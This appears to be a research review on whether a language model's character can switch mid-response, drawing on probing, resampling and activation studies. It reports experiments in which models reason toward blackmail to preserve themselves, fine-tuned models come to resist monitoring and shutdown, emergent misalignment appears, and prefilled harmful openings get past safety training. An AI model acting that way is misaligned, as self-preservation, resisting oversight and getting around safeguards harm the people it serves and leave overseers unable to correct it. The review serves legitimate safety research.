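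The classifier may therefore partly track which answer suits the current speaker. Training it on opposite-day conversations would remove only one version of that problem. Sturgeon and colleagues could separate what suits the speaker from what is true more directly. In their model, the direction for what a figure would endorse was almost at right angles to the direction for truth. The most likely explanation for both results is that a conversation can change which answer fits the speaker without erasing the model's factual knowledge. Someone could test this by challenging Gemma after the chakra conversation, as Sturgeon and colleagues challenged their model when it played Darwin. If Gemma withdrew its claims and reasoned from ordinary facts, the reversal would be part of the role it was playing.

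### Whose preferences does the model represent?

Preferences seem to follow the role more closely than facts do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to calculate how much it favoured each one. They trained a probe to predict these values from the activations at the end of the prompt. For new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.87.

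The researchers next took 500 harmful tasks, each with a harmless counterpart, and supplied responses that carried them out. When the model had no role, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When the model was told to be evil, the probe scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes the meaning of text did not show this reversal on the same conversations, so the wording of the prompt is unlikely to explain the result.

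The direction also influences choices. Gilg and colleagues steered the model towards one task and away from the other while it played six roles. The model chose a task about 95% of the time when steered towards it and about 5% of the time when steered away. In open-ended conversation, steering that made the evil character more evil did not measurably make the Assistant more evil.

This is evidence against the idea that the Assistant's preferences stay unchanged while the model plays a role. If they did, a probe trained on the Assistant should still have given harmful tasks the lower score. The researchers also looked for a preference shared by all the characters, which might be expected if a single hidden agent were playing them, and found no clear sign of one. But the probe's correlation with the evil character's own preferences was only 0.24, so it explained about 6% of their variation,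 compared with 75% for the Assistant. The probe could be missing the Assistant's reservations. An Assistant that was only acting would also have to keep track of what the evil character wants, and the probe could be picking that up.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness differs with the character the model is playing. When the model plays a role, a low reading on the Assistant's vector could therefore mean that the trait is weak or that the model represents it differently in that role.

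### Features that roles share with the Assistant

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for parts of the Assistant inside its roles. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as dogs or teaching. They gave Gemma 3 4B emotional messages from users, which it answered as itself, a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy. They also had it write stories about other characters.

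One feature, which makes the model comfort the user, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four roles, but was almost absent from the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that roles keep a core of the Assistant and add to it, whereas characters in stories lack that core. The comforting feature is weak evidence for this, because none of the four roles was hostile, a kind janitor would also comfort an upset customer, and a story has no customer to comfort. A feature for being Gemma, Google's language model, is better evidence. It was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the role, and hardly ever in the stories.

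Roles and stories also shared what the researchers call *immersive simulation mode*. Suppressing two features associated with it made the model sound like the Assistant trying to write a character, while strengthening them made it speak more fully as the character. One of these features was active in nearly all samples for the janitor, robot and dog, in 45% for the teacher, and in 4% for the Assistant. The Assistant's share rose to 23% when users expressed stress, and in some emotional conversations the Assistant began to add stage directions without being asked to play a character.

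In a small follow-up, another model played the user in ten-turn conversations, 12 emotional and 12 neutral. In the emotional ones, Gemma's immersion feature was strongly active from its first response. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B started at zero and reached the level typical of that model's role-play by the fourth turn. Neither model became immersed in the neutral conversations.

On three of the emotional prompts, though, Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical. Danilov and colleagues suggest that another mechanism, perhaps the one behind refusals, can override or mask the immersion. If so, a model could refuse in the Assistant's words while still immersed in a role, and the smuggler captain's refusal would not by itself show that the model had left the role.

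## Can the character change in the middle of a response?

The smuggler captain's refusal is hard to interpret because there is only one sample of the response. A researcher with access to the model can generate more by keeping the text up to some token t, having the model write many new endings from there, and repeating this for different values of t. If the endings from one point disagree but those from a few tokens later agree, the tokens in between caused the change.

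Take the router response again, and suppose that 5% of the model's responses to the question end with a cold character. A researcher picks one of these, cuts it at several points and samples 200 endings from each. After each ending, the researcher asks for advice about a sick parent, and a judge model marks the advice as kind or cold. The share of cold answers might follow any of these invented patterns:

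| Text kept | Settled in the opening | Settled gradually | Settled at "Or don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| First five tokens | 90% | 8% | 5% |
| Up to "green light" | 94% | 30% | 6% |
| Up to "check the cable" | 96% | 55% | 5% |
| Up to "Or don't" | 97% | 68% | 59% |
| Whole response | 99% | 95% | 97% |

The share climbs from 5% to nearly 100% in every column because the researcher chose a response that turned out cold, so only the shape and timing of the climb can be evidence of a switch. In the last column, the model would nearly always have stayed kind if it had restarted after "check the cable". All the copies cut at that point start in the same state, because the model computes its activations from the text and their text is identical. Any difference between their endings comes from tokens sampled later. If a cynic had already taken over without showing it, most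 of the endings would be cold.

Sampling more endings at each cut also reduces random error. With 20 endings per cut and a true share of 50%, the measured share has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring cuts has a standard error of 16 points. A jump of 15 points could therefore easily be due to chance. With 200 endings per cut, the standard errors fall to 3.5 and 5 points.

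Nobody seems to have published this experiment with character as the outcome. The closest studies resample answers to questions.

### Where an answer is decided

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for *forking tokens*, single tokens where sampling an alternative leads to a very different outcome. They took responses from GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, most with about 30 questions. At every token, they tried each alternative that had at least a 5% chance and sampled 30 continuations from it. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to detect abrupt changes in how often each answer came up. Analysing each response took about a million tokens.

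The test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in 27% to 43% of responses to four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. It found none in a coin-flipping task. Some changes were obvious. One question depended on which American actress was born on 19 June 1972, and the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Others were harder to explain. In a problem about electricity bills, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket and $504 if it wrote "by".

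When the task was to write a story, only 7% of responses had an abrupt change. Of the seven tasks, this one is the closest to writing as a character. But the model had to finish with one of two given endings, so the test measured which ending it was heading for, not who was telling the story.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a response was to avoid sampling any token that would have sharply changed the outcome. The average for each of the seven tasks was between 13% and 33%. Even small risks at each token add up over a whole response.

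Newer results suggest that the mix of likely answers changes little in most of the text between forks. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, sampling 200 continuations for each likely token. They resampled one model at every token and the other, which writes long chains of reasoning, at every sentence. With this many samples, most of the apparent jitter in the mix of answers disappeared. The mix stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then changed suddenly at a few points. The remaining noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as it would if it came only from sampling. Resampling at wide intervals missed the forks, and the error near them more than doubled when the researchers resampled at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth. They haven't tested larger models or open-ended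 outcomes.

A researcher can't find forks just by looking for tokens the model is unsure about. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that the uncertainty is often between near-synonyms or variants such as "company" and "company's", where the choice doesn't change the outcome. Some outcomes also have no decisive point. In *How Language Models Fail* (2026), some failed chains of reasoning have a point of commitment, after which the model's uncertainty adds little information about the result, while in others the result stays open until the end.

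### A theorem about sudden decisions

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, explain why such jumps should be common. Their theorem is about groups of responses, which here could be the responses of helpers, cynics and pirates. Take responses by cynics, cut each one at token t and let the model finish them. Suppose that the cut texts are hard to tell apart from those of helpers and cynics together, differing by at most a small number ε, and that pirates' cut texts overlap with this combined group by at most ε². The new endings will then be close to the ordinary mix of helpers and cynics:

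distance from the ordinary mix ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

The distance is the largest difference in any outcome's probability between the two sets of responses. W is the pirates' share of all responses divided by the combined share of helpers and cynics. If ε is 0.05 and pirates are the minority, the limit is 0.085, so the share of cold endings can't differ from its usual value by more than 8.5 percentage points. The text so far is enough to rule out pirates, but it doesn't yet help distinguish cynics from helpers.

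A *critical window* is the stretch of text in which two such groups become distinguishable. If a cynic's response is cut off before the window, the model may finish it as a helper would, but if it is cut off after the window, the model finishes it as a cynic. The window can be a single token or very long. In one worked example, each step of the text slightly favours one group, and halving that advantage makes the window about four times as long. A cynic who insults the user would be distinguishable from the helper within a few words, whereas a slightly less honest helper might take pages to tell apart.

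The theorem applies whether or not the speaker changes, including to a fixed mixture, in which one character writes the whole response. A critical window therefore shows when the outcome becomes settled, not that one character has replaced another.

Li and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 3.1 8B with fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one with a choice between a pirate and a ninja. The jumps in probability came exactly where the model wrote the first letters that identified its choice. They then took three small models' reasoning on 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks, cut it off at various fractions of its length, and sampled 100 new endings from each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On competition mathematics, critical windows appeared in 42% of Llama's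 responses, 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen 2.5's.

Responses with critical windows were also less accurate, by as much as 73 percentage points on one benchmark. Part of this gap is arithmetic. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, the probability of the final answer starts at 90% in a correct response and can't rise much, while in a wrong response it starts at 10% or less and has to rise much further. The probability of a rare character also starts low, so a researcher who studies only responses that ended badly will find critical windows in many of them.

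### From answers to conduct

Choosing to blackmail someone is closer to a matter of character than choosing a multiple-choice answer is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a test scenario where the model could threaten to expose a man's affair. For each model, they took 20 written chains of reasoning that led to blackmail and sampled 100 new continuations at every sentence.

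Removing a sentence once doesn't show how much it mattered, because the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, then measured the effect on the outcome. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. The statements that sound most like a new character were therefore a poor guide to where the decision was made. The researchers didn't ask the models about anything unrelated to the scenario, so their results show where the decision to blackmail was made but not whether the character changed.

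They also compared ways of inserting a sentence, such as one that expresses doubt or raises an ethical concern. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or took from other responses had effects near zero on average. Sentences that the model had produced when resampled at that same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. So in the test of pasting sour sentences into a response that is going well, the response might stay kind only because the pasted sentences didn't fit. It would be better to resample at that point until the model writes a sour sentence of its own.

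Some influences build up gradually instead of acting through a fork. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint towards a wrong answer and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added this reasoning to a prompt without the hint, one more sentence at a time, and resampled the ending each time. Across 40 questions, the share of endings with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A character could plausibly build up in the same way, for example with each sentence a little colder than it would otherwise have been.

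### The first few tokens

Safety training seems to mostly affect the first few words of a response, which is the main finding of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024). Those words usually show whether the model is refusing. If an attacker writes the opening for the model, such as "Sure, here are the steps", the model often goes on to give the steps, because training changed the rest of the response less.

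Li and colleagues treat this as a critical window at the start of the response. Refusals and harmful answers diverge within a few tokens, and a model that has seen few examples of recovery is unlikely to switch from a harmful answer to a refusal. Their theory therefore predicts that training on responses that begin harmfully and then recover will help, as Qi and colleagues had found.

How far into a response safety training has an effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of harmful responses at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, a method that presents the training examples in stages suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged over three models. It also made the models more resistant to harmful openings supplied to them. So there is no fixed number of tokens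 after which a model must continue as it began.

A model that gives harmful instructions after a supplied opening can apparently still recognise the harm as it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful responses and read the activations there. Those activations distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones, and more clearly the longer the response had run. The signal was much weaker at the response's own tokens. This is some evidence that the model hasn't switched to a character who doesn't care about harm. The sick-parent test would show whether the speaker still has the Assistant's other values at that point.

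### Can a model settle on something without writing it down?

If a model can settle on a number without stating it, it might also settle on a character before its words reveal which one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines this kind of early commitment for answers. The *onset* is the first token at which a reader could identify the answer. The *commitment time* is the first token before the onset at which the model favours that answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't change afterwards. If the model commits at token 30 and the answer becomes readable at token 50, the lead is 20 tokens.

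Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can hold a number that they never write. They asked 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10, supplied a reply in which the model confirmed that it had done so, and then asked whether the number was 1. In separate copies they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If the model has a number in mind and answers honestly, the shares of "Yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1:

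P(Yes to 1) + P(Yes to 2) + … + P(Yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered "No" to almost everything, as if they had picked no number. Three models came close to 1. One of them, a version of GPT-4o, had a sum of 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

Even a sum of 1 wouldn't have shown that the model had already chosen a number. The text before the question was identical in every trial, so a number chosen before the question would have been the same each time, and the model would have said "Yes" to it in all 200 trials and never to any other. GPT-4o said "Yes" to 7 in about 60% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, so sampling decided at least some of the answers after the question arrived. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake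 of taking a later report of a choice as proof that the choice already existed. The same mistake is easy to make with character. If a model turns cold and then explains that it had been pretending to be kind, the explanation is more text and isn't evidence about its earlier state.

Huang and colleagues' second experiment is less convincing. Two versions of GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The smaller model contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and the larger one reached the end in 13.5% of games. But when the researchers named the object for the larger model and supplied the correct rankings, it still failed in 72.5% of games. Most of its contradictions could therefore have come from poor comparisons rather than a change of object.

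Models settle some things before they begin to write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B open prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and sampled 50 responses to each. The chat model kept choosing the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied much more. When the researchers supplied an opening about a different topic, the chat model was less certain of its next tokens for the rest of the response. They could also change whether the model reported that someone else had written its opening by swapping in different cached results for the user's message, which suggests that the model had stored an intended topic in those results.

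The two studies are compatible because one prompt can make a topic so likely that the model plans for it, while another can leave ten numbers possible without the model selecting any of them. If character works the same way, a strong system prompt could determine the character before the first token, while an ambiguous one would leave it to sampling.

### One fine-tuned model, two kinds of answer

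Emergent misalignment is a natural place to look for diverging characters, because the same fine-tuned model gives both good and terrible answers to the same question. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen 2.5 14B after fine-tuning on bad advice. A judge model marked 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. The rate ranged from zero on some of the 83 questions to nearly half on others, and 58 questions received at least one misaligned answer.

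Some of those zeros may be luck. Most questions had only 12 answers across three training runs. If the true rate for a question were 10%, all 12 answers would still be good 28% of the time.

The rate of misaligned answers also depends heavily on the questions and the training data. Nadaf cites the original 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, which found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. In Nadaf's own models, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, no more than training on the same code presented as teaching material. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect more brittle than earlier reports had implied. In that study, misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

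The good and bad answers to a question must part at some sampled token, since the model is in the same state each time it starts. Nobody appears to have shown where. Most studies score finished answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also measures how strongly a model favours a prepared bad answer over a good one, but averages over all the tokens:

q = (1/n) × [sum over the n tokens of log P(token | question and earlier tokens)]

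Suppose that fine-tuning raises the log-probability of three tokens in a 100-token answer by 2 each and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by 0.06, just as it would if the log-probability of every token rose by 0.06, so the average can't show whether the answer forks at particular tokens. *TAME* (2026) examines single tokens, but it looks for the tokens in the training data that cause misalignment, not the tokens in an answer where misalignment begins.

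Resampling would fill this gap without much compute. A researcher could take bad answers to one question, cut them after 1, 5, 20 and 50 tokens, have the model finish each one many times, and record how many of the new endings are also bad. If nearly all of them are bad after five tokens, the model in effect picks a character at the start of each response. If many are good even after 50 tokens, the model moves in and out of the bad character within a response. The researcher would also need to ask about another subject at each cut, because a model can finish a bad answer just to stay consistent with what it has already written, and still answer other questions normally.

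### Losing track of who is speaking

The clearest documented change of speaker within one output comes from a voice model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (2024) describes rare cases during testing in which the model began imitating the user's voice without being asked to. In the published example, it suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's.

This change of voice needn't have been a change of character. A model trained to continue recordings of two people can continue as either of them. If it loses track of whose turn it is, the most likely next sound may be the other person's voice. A text model does the equivalent when it runs past the end of its own turn and writes the user's next message. Marks and colleagues deliberately had a model do this in their coin-toss experiment.

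To tell whether a model has changed character or only lost track of whose turn it is, we can mark the start of a new assistant turn. This should bring back the Assistant, with its usual answers about the sick parent, if the model has only lost track, but a changed character should persist. The model's uncertainty might also help distinguish the two. G. and Lindsey found that five chat models were much less certain of the next token during the user's turns than during their own, so a sudden rise in uncertainty would be consistent with the model having begun to write as the user. It wouldn't prove this, because any unexpected text has a similar effect.

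Sudden changes in text are often even harder to classify. Li and colleagues mention two well-known incidents: Claude stopped a coding demonstration to look at pictures of Yellowstone, and Gemini threatened a student who was using it to study. The first looks like a change of task. The second seems more like a change of character, but without generating the ending several times or asking the model about other subjects, we can't rule out that it was one strange response with no lasting change in disposition.

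Software can also combine output from two versions of a character in one response. *Persona Switch* (2026) describes a method that generates each step of an answer twice, once with a persona in the prompt and once without, and keeps the version with the higher token confidence. In two models, this raised average scores by 3.1 and 4.4 percentage points over the best alternative. The combined steps fit together well enough to solve problems, so a coherent answer doesn't prove that one character wrote all of it.

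### Topic, compliance and character

These experiments establish that a few tokens can decide how a response turns out and that much can be settled early, but not that what is settled is a set of dispositions. A model that has settled on haggis before its first word can still describe it warmly or with contempt. A refusal could come from a kind character or a merely cautious one, and a wrong answer about an actress reveals almost nothing about the character giving it.

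G. and Lindsey also tested characters more directly. They had Llama 3.1 70B write responses under eight personas, including the default Assistant, and then measured how confident the model's predictions were when it read each response under each persona. Its predictions were most confident when it read a response under the same persona that wrote it, especially when that persona was the Assistant. The predictions therefore depend on whether the text sounds like the character the model has been told to be. A pirate's sentence in the Assistant's response would make the model's next predictions less confident, which might make an unusual continuation more likely.

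There are few points where such a sentence could begin, however. When Llama 3.1 70B continued its own chat responses, its median uncertainty about the next token was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text. If only two tokens were possible, 0.02 nats would mean that the less likely one had about a 0.3% chance. So at most points in an ordinary response, one token is almost certain, and a change of character by chance would have to begin at one of the few points where others are plausible. These results are for simple questions and a fairly old model. G. and Lindsey didn't test long agentic tasks, where the model's own text alternates with files and search results written by others.

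Different parts of a character may also settle at different times. Tone affects nearly every sentence, so resampled endings should agree on it early. Honesty about money may not affect a response about routers at all, so the endings could agree completely on tone even if the model's honesty isn't settled. A judge who reads only the endings would therefore tend to conclude too early that the model has committed to a character.

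The missing experiment could be run with existing tools. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) replaced fixed answers with a judge model that compares the meanings of 20 open-ended continuations at each position. A study of character could use the same design with a different question for the judge and more endings. Cutting each response at ten points and generating 200 endings from each point, with 300 tokens covering an ending and one follow-up answer, would take 600,000 tokens per response, which is fewer than Bigelow and colleagues used for each of theirs in 2024.

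## What do a model's activations show from one token to the next?

To look for a switch, a researcher could compute the projection onto a persona vector at every token of a single response, which would be faster than generating hundreds of endings at every cut. But Beckmann and Butlin describe a model's position on the Assistant Axis as fluctuating from token to token within a range, so the researcher also needs a way to tell a change of character from ordinary fluctuation.

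### A character as a region

Beckmann and Butlin propose that a character corresponds to a region of activation space, not a point. The region is a set of ranges, one for each of several persona vectors. Movement inside it would be like a change of mood, and only a move into another region would be a change of character. Their main example is the conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually began to talk as if it were conscious, a character they call Aura. Their plot of the conversation has one average per turn, so it doesn't show how far the activations move between tokens.

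If characters shade smoothly into each other, a researcher could draw the boundary of Aura anywhere. Beckmann and Butlin therefore suggest that some regions are *basins of attraction*, which the model tends to end up in and resists leaving. They also require that being in the region affects the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

A researcher could test for this resistance by leading a model out of a region and back. Suppose that each message about AI consciousness counts as +1 and each how-to question as −1, and that the model starts answering as Aura when the total reaches 6. Under the mixture formula, only the total matters, so the Assistant should return as soon as the total falls below 6. If Aura is a basin, the model might stay Aura until the total falls to 1. Its character at totals between 1 and 6 would then depend on which character it had before. The researcher would have to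 write the model's earlier replies in advance and keep them neutral, because an Aura-like reply would add to the evidence for Aura.

Finding that responses form clusters would be weaker evidence. If most responses lie near either the Assistant or Aura, the researcher may have collected few intermediate conversations.

The evidence for basins is partial so far. Post-training concentrates the model on the Assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin point out that Qwen left that region only when the user kept pushing. But in Lu and colleagues' conversations, the latest message predicted the model's position well. That doesn't suggest much resistance to moving, although successive messages were on related topics.

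The evil character from emergent misalignment is a second candidate. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2025 finding that fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifts models in much the same direction as fine-tuning on extreme sports. They also cite a finding that models that turn evil during a conversation are hard to bring back. The shared direction shows that training easily produces this character, but not that a boundary separates it from other characters.

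For Aura, they cite a 2025 study in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 short exchanges where it claimed to be conscious. The model also began to express dislike of monitoring and shutdown and a desire for autonomy, a fairly broad change in disposition. The evidence that Aura is hard to displace is weaker. Activation capping removed the Aura-like behaviour, but capping acts at every token, so it doesn't show what the model would do once the capping stopped.

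### Eight directions in one chain of reasoning

Herrmann and colleagues recorded movement between tokens in much more detail. They tracked eight "reasoning personas", based on Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 account of how people solve mathematical problems. An interpreter reads the problem, an analyst looks for its structure, and a planner, a solver and an explorer work on it. A verifier checks the results, a monitor keeps track of progress, and an arbiter commits to an answer. They built a vector for each persona in the usual way, then projected four open-weight models' activations onto all eight while the models answered 2,660 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Three of the models reason at length before answering, and the fourth, Qwen 2.5 14B, is an ordinary chat model.

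Herrmann and colleagues call the resulting set of eight curves a *polylogue*. One of their measures is *volatility*, the standard deviation of a projection over the response. Another is the switching rate, the share of steps at which a different vector takes the lead. The two can disagree, as in these invented projections over eight tokens:

| Solver | Verifier | Volatility of verifier | Switching rate |
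|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.9, 5.1, 4.9, 5.1, 4.9, 5.1, 4.9, 5.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 4 | 14% |

The second response has a lower switching rate than the first, even though it has one large, lasting change. In the first response, the lead changes at every step only because the two vectors are almost tied.

Near ties are likely in the real data because the vectors overlap. The cosine of the angle between the solver and verifier vectors is about 0.75 in size, where 1 would put them on the same line and 0 at right angles. The researchers also calculated an *effective rank*:

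r = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

Each p is the share of the vectors' total variance that lies along one independent direction. Eight equal shares would give a rank of 8. If one direction had 70% of the variance and three others had 10% each, the rank would be 1/0.52, or 1.9. The four models' ranks ranged from 1.85 to 3.74, so the eight vectors amount to only about two to four independent ones.

On average, the curves follow a sensible pattern, with the interpreter leading at the beginning of a response, the arbiter leading at the end, and the explorer and solver staying strong in between. To compare the activations with the text, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B label each paragraph with one persona, then ranked the eight vectors by their average projection over that paragraph. A paragraph scores 1 if the labelled persona ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. A random ranking would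 average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8)/8, or 0.34. A more demanding baseline ignores the activations and always ranks the most common labels first.

| Model | Match with text: common labels first | Match with text: persona vectors | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
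| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama Nemotron Nano 8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The persona vectors beat the frequency baseline in only two of the four models, and in one of those by 0.01. In Qwen, they were barely better than chance. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this is because a few labels cover most of the paragraphs, which makes the baseline hard to beat, and because a paragraph can involve several kinds of reasoning at once.

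They also used the curves to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, and were right between 61% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Projections onto eight random directions did about as well, so the activations contain information about correctness, but nothing links that information to the personas. The switching rate was not among the five most useful features for any of the models. For the DeepSeek model, the most useful feature was the monitor's projection at the last token. High values were associated with wrong answers, perhaps because the model had committed to an answer while its confidence was still low.

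The last two columns of the table come from a steering experiment on 504 other questions. For each model, the researchers took the five features that best predicted correctness, such as the interpreter's projection in the first paragraph, and added or subtracted each feature's vector in the paragraph where that feature was measured. The three gains are about 4, 11 and 22 more correct answers, and the researchers give no significance tests. Phi-4-reasoning lost about 73, which is too many to be chance. The steering may simply have damaged its text, because the researchers used the highest strength they had tried, which they chose earlier with a different set of personas. They also didn't steer along random directions for comparison, so even the gains may have little to do with the personas.

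Even a perfect match between the vectors and the text wouldn't have shown that several characters were present, because a planner and a verifier can have the same values and give the same advice about a sick parent. Herrmann and colleagues use "persona" only to describe patterns in the activations.

### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models do well partly because they simulate a debate among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to the most closely related ordinary chat models. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 21 percentage points more likely to contain a shift of perspective than its counterpart's, and QwQ's was 38 points more likely.

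A judge model counted the perspectives in each chain of reasoning, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one, and assigned every token to one of them. When R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge counted seven perspectives. One produced alternatives, and another checked that they kept the meaning, objecting that a suggestion added something that "wasn't in the original". The judge counted only one perspective in the chat model's reasoning about the same sentence.

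To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So it can usually tell different people apart, but this test doesn't show whether it would mistake one mathematician who keeps changing her mind in her notes for several people. The chat model's reasoning is only a partial check, because it contained little self-correction. Text in which a single author argues with themselves would be a better one.

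Kim and colleagues also studied activations in a smaller model derived from R1 and found a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. The model's task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, much more than strengthening randomly chosen features did. With the feature strengthened, the model's reasoning also contained more disagreement and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise.

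That wider range is weak evidence of several voices. One of the features responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration, so a single solver who got stuck would activate it too. The steered model also checked its results nearly six more times per puzzle, so the surprise might help by prompting a single solver to check. But the researchers estimated that only about a fifth of the gain came through checking and similar strategies.

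Their training experiments more strongly support the idea that a conversational form helps. When they rewarded a small base model only for correct answers and proper formatting, its output began to include objections and questions to itself. Shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to find answers with fewer of them. In another experiment, models first trained on dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue-trained models solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the monologue-trained models.

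None of this shows that the perspectives are characters in the sense that matters for testing a model. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. By their measure, R1's perspectives were more alike in conscientiousness than its chat counterpart's. Kim and colleagues also didn't ask the model unrelated questions at points where its reasoning took different perspectives. If the perspective concerned with preserving the meaning lasts for two sentences, and the model's advice about a sick parent is the same before, during and after them, the model hasn't switched characters. The weak match in Herrmann and colleagues' study also shows that the labels a judge gives to paragraphs may not correspond to much in the activations.

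### Emotions in the passage and in the speaker

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotional states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that persist the way a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the mean across all the emotions to get a vector for each emotion.

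These vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the current passage, not a lasting state of the speaker. In one conversation, a user asked about an attached contract that was missing. The "surprised" vector stayed low during the user's message and rose sharply when the model's reasoning reached the words "I don't see". In a blackmail scenario like the one Macar and colleagues used, the "desperate" vector rose as the model read a man's plea to keep his affair secret. It was high again while the model planned the blackmail, then dropped when the model replied to a friendly email from the chief executive.

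The vector for the current speaker's emotion is almost the same whether the speaker is the user, the Assistant or a character called Person 1. The other party's emotions have a separate set of vectors, nearly at right angles to the first. A projection can therefore jump between turns just because the speaker has changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the Assistant Axis similarly describes the user at tokens in the user's messages. When they capped Qwen's activations only while it was writing, its projections on those messages hardly changed.

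Sofroniew and colleagues then trained a classifier specifically to find a lasting emotion. It had to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt in dialogues where the character expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On dialogues it hadn't seen, it was right 39% of the time when the topic was neutral and 71% to 83% in the other conditions, compared with about 7% by chance. But it responded very weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues, so its accuracy may not be evidence of a lasting emotional state.

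Some emotional context carries over to later tokens. In one test, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in words that were the same in both versions. In the model's later layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differed somewhat between the versions during the identical words, and clearly at the colon just before the model's response. Across eight other prompts, the emotions measured over the first 20 tokens of the response had a correlation of 0.87 with those at this colon, but only 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. The model therefore seems to prepare an emotional tone before it writes anything.

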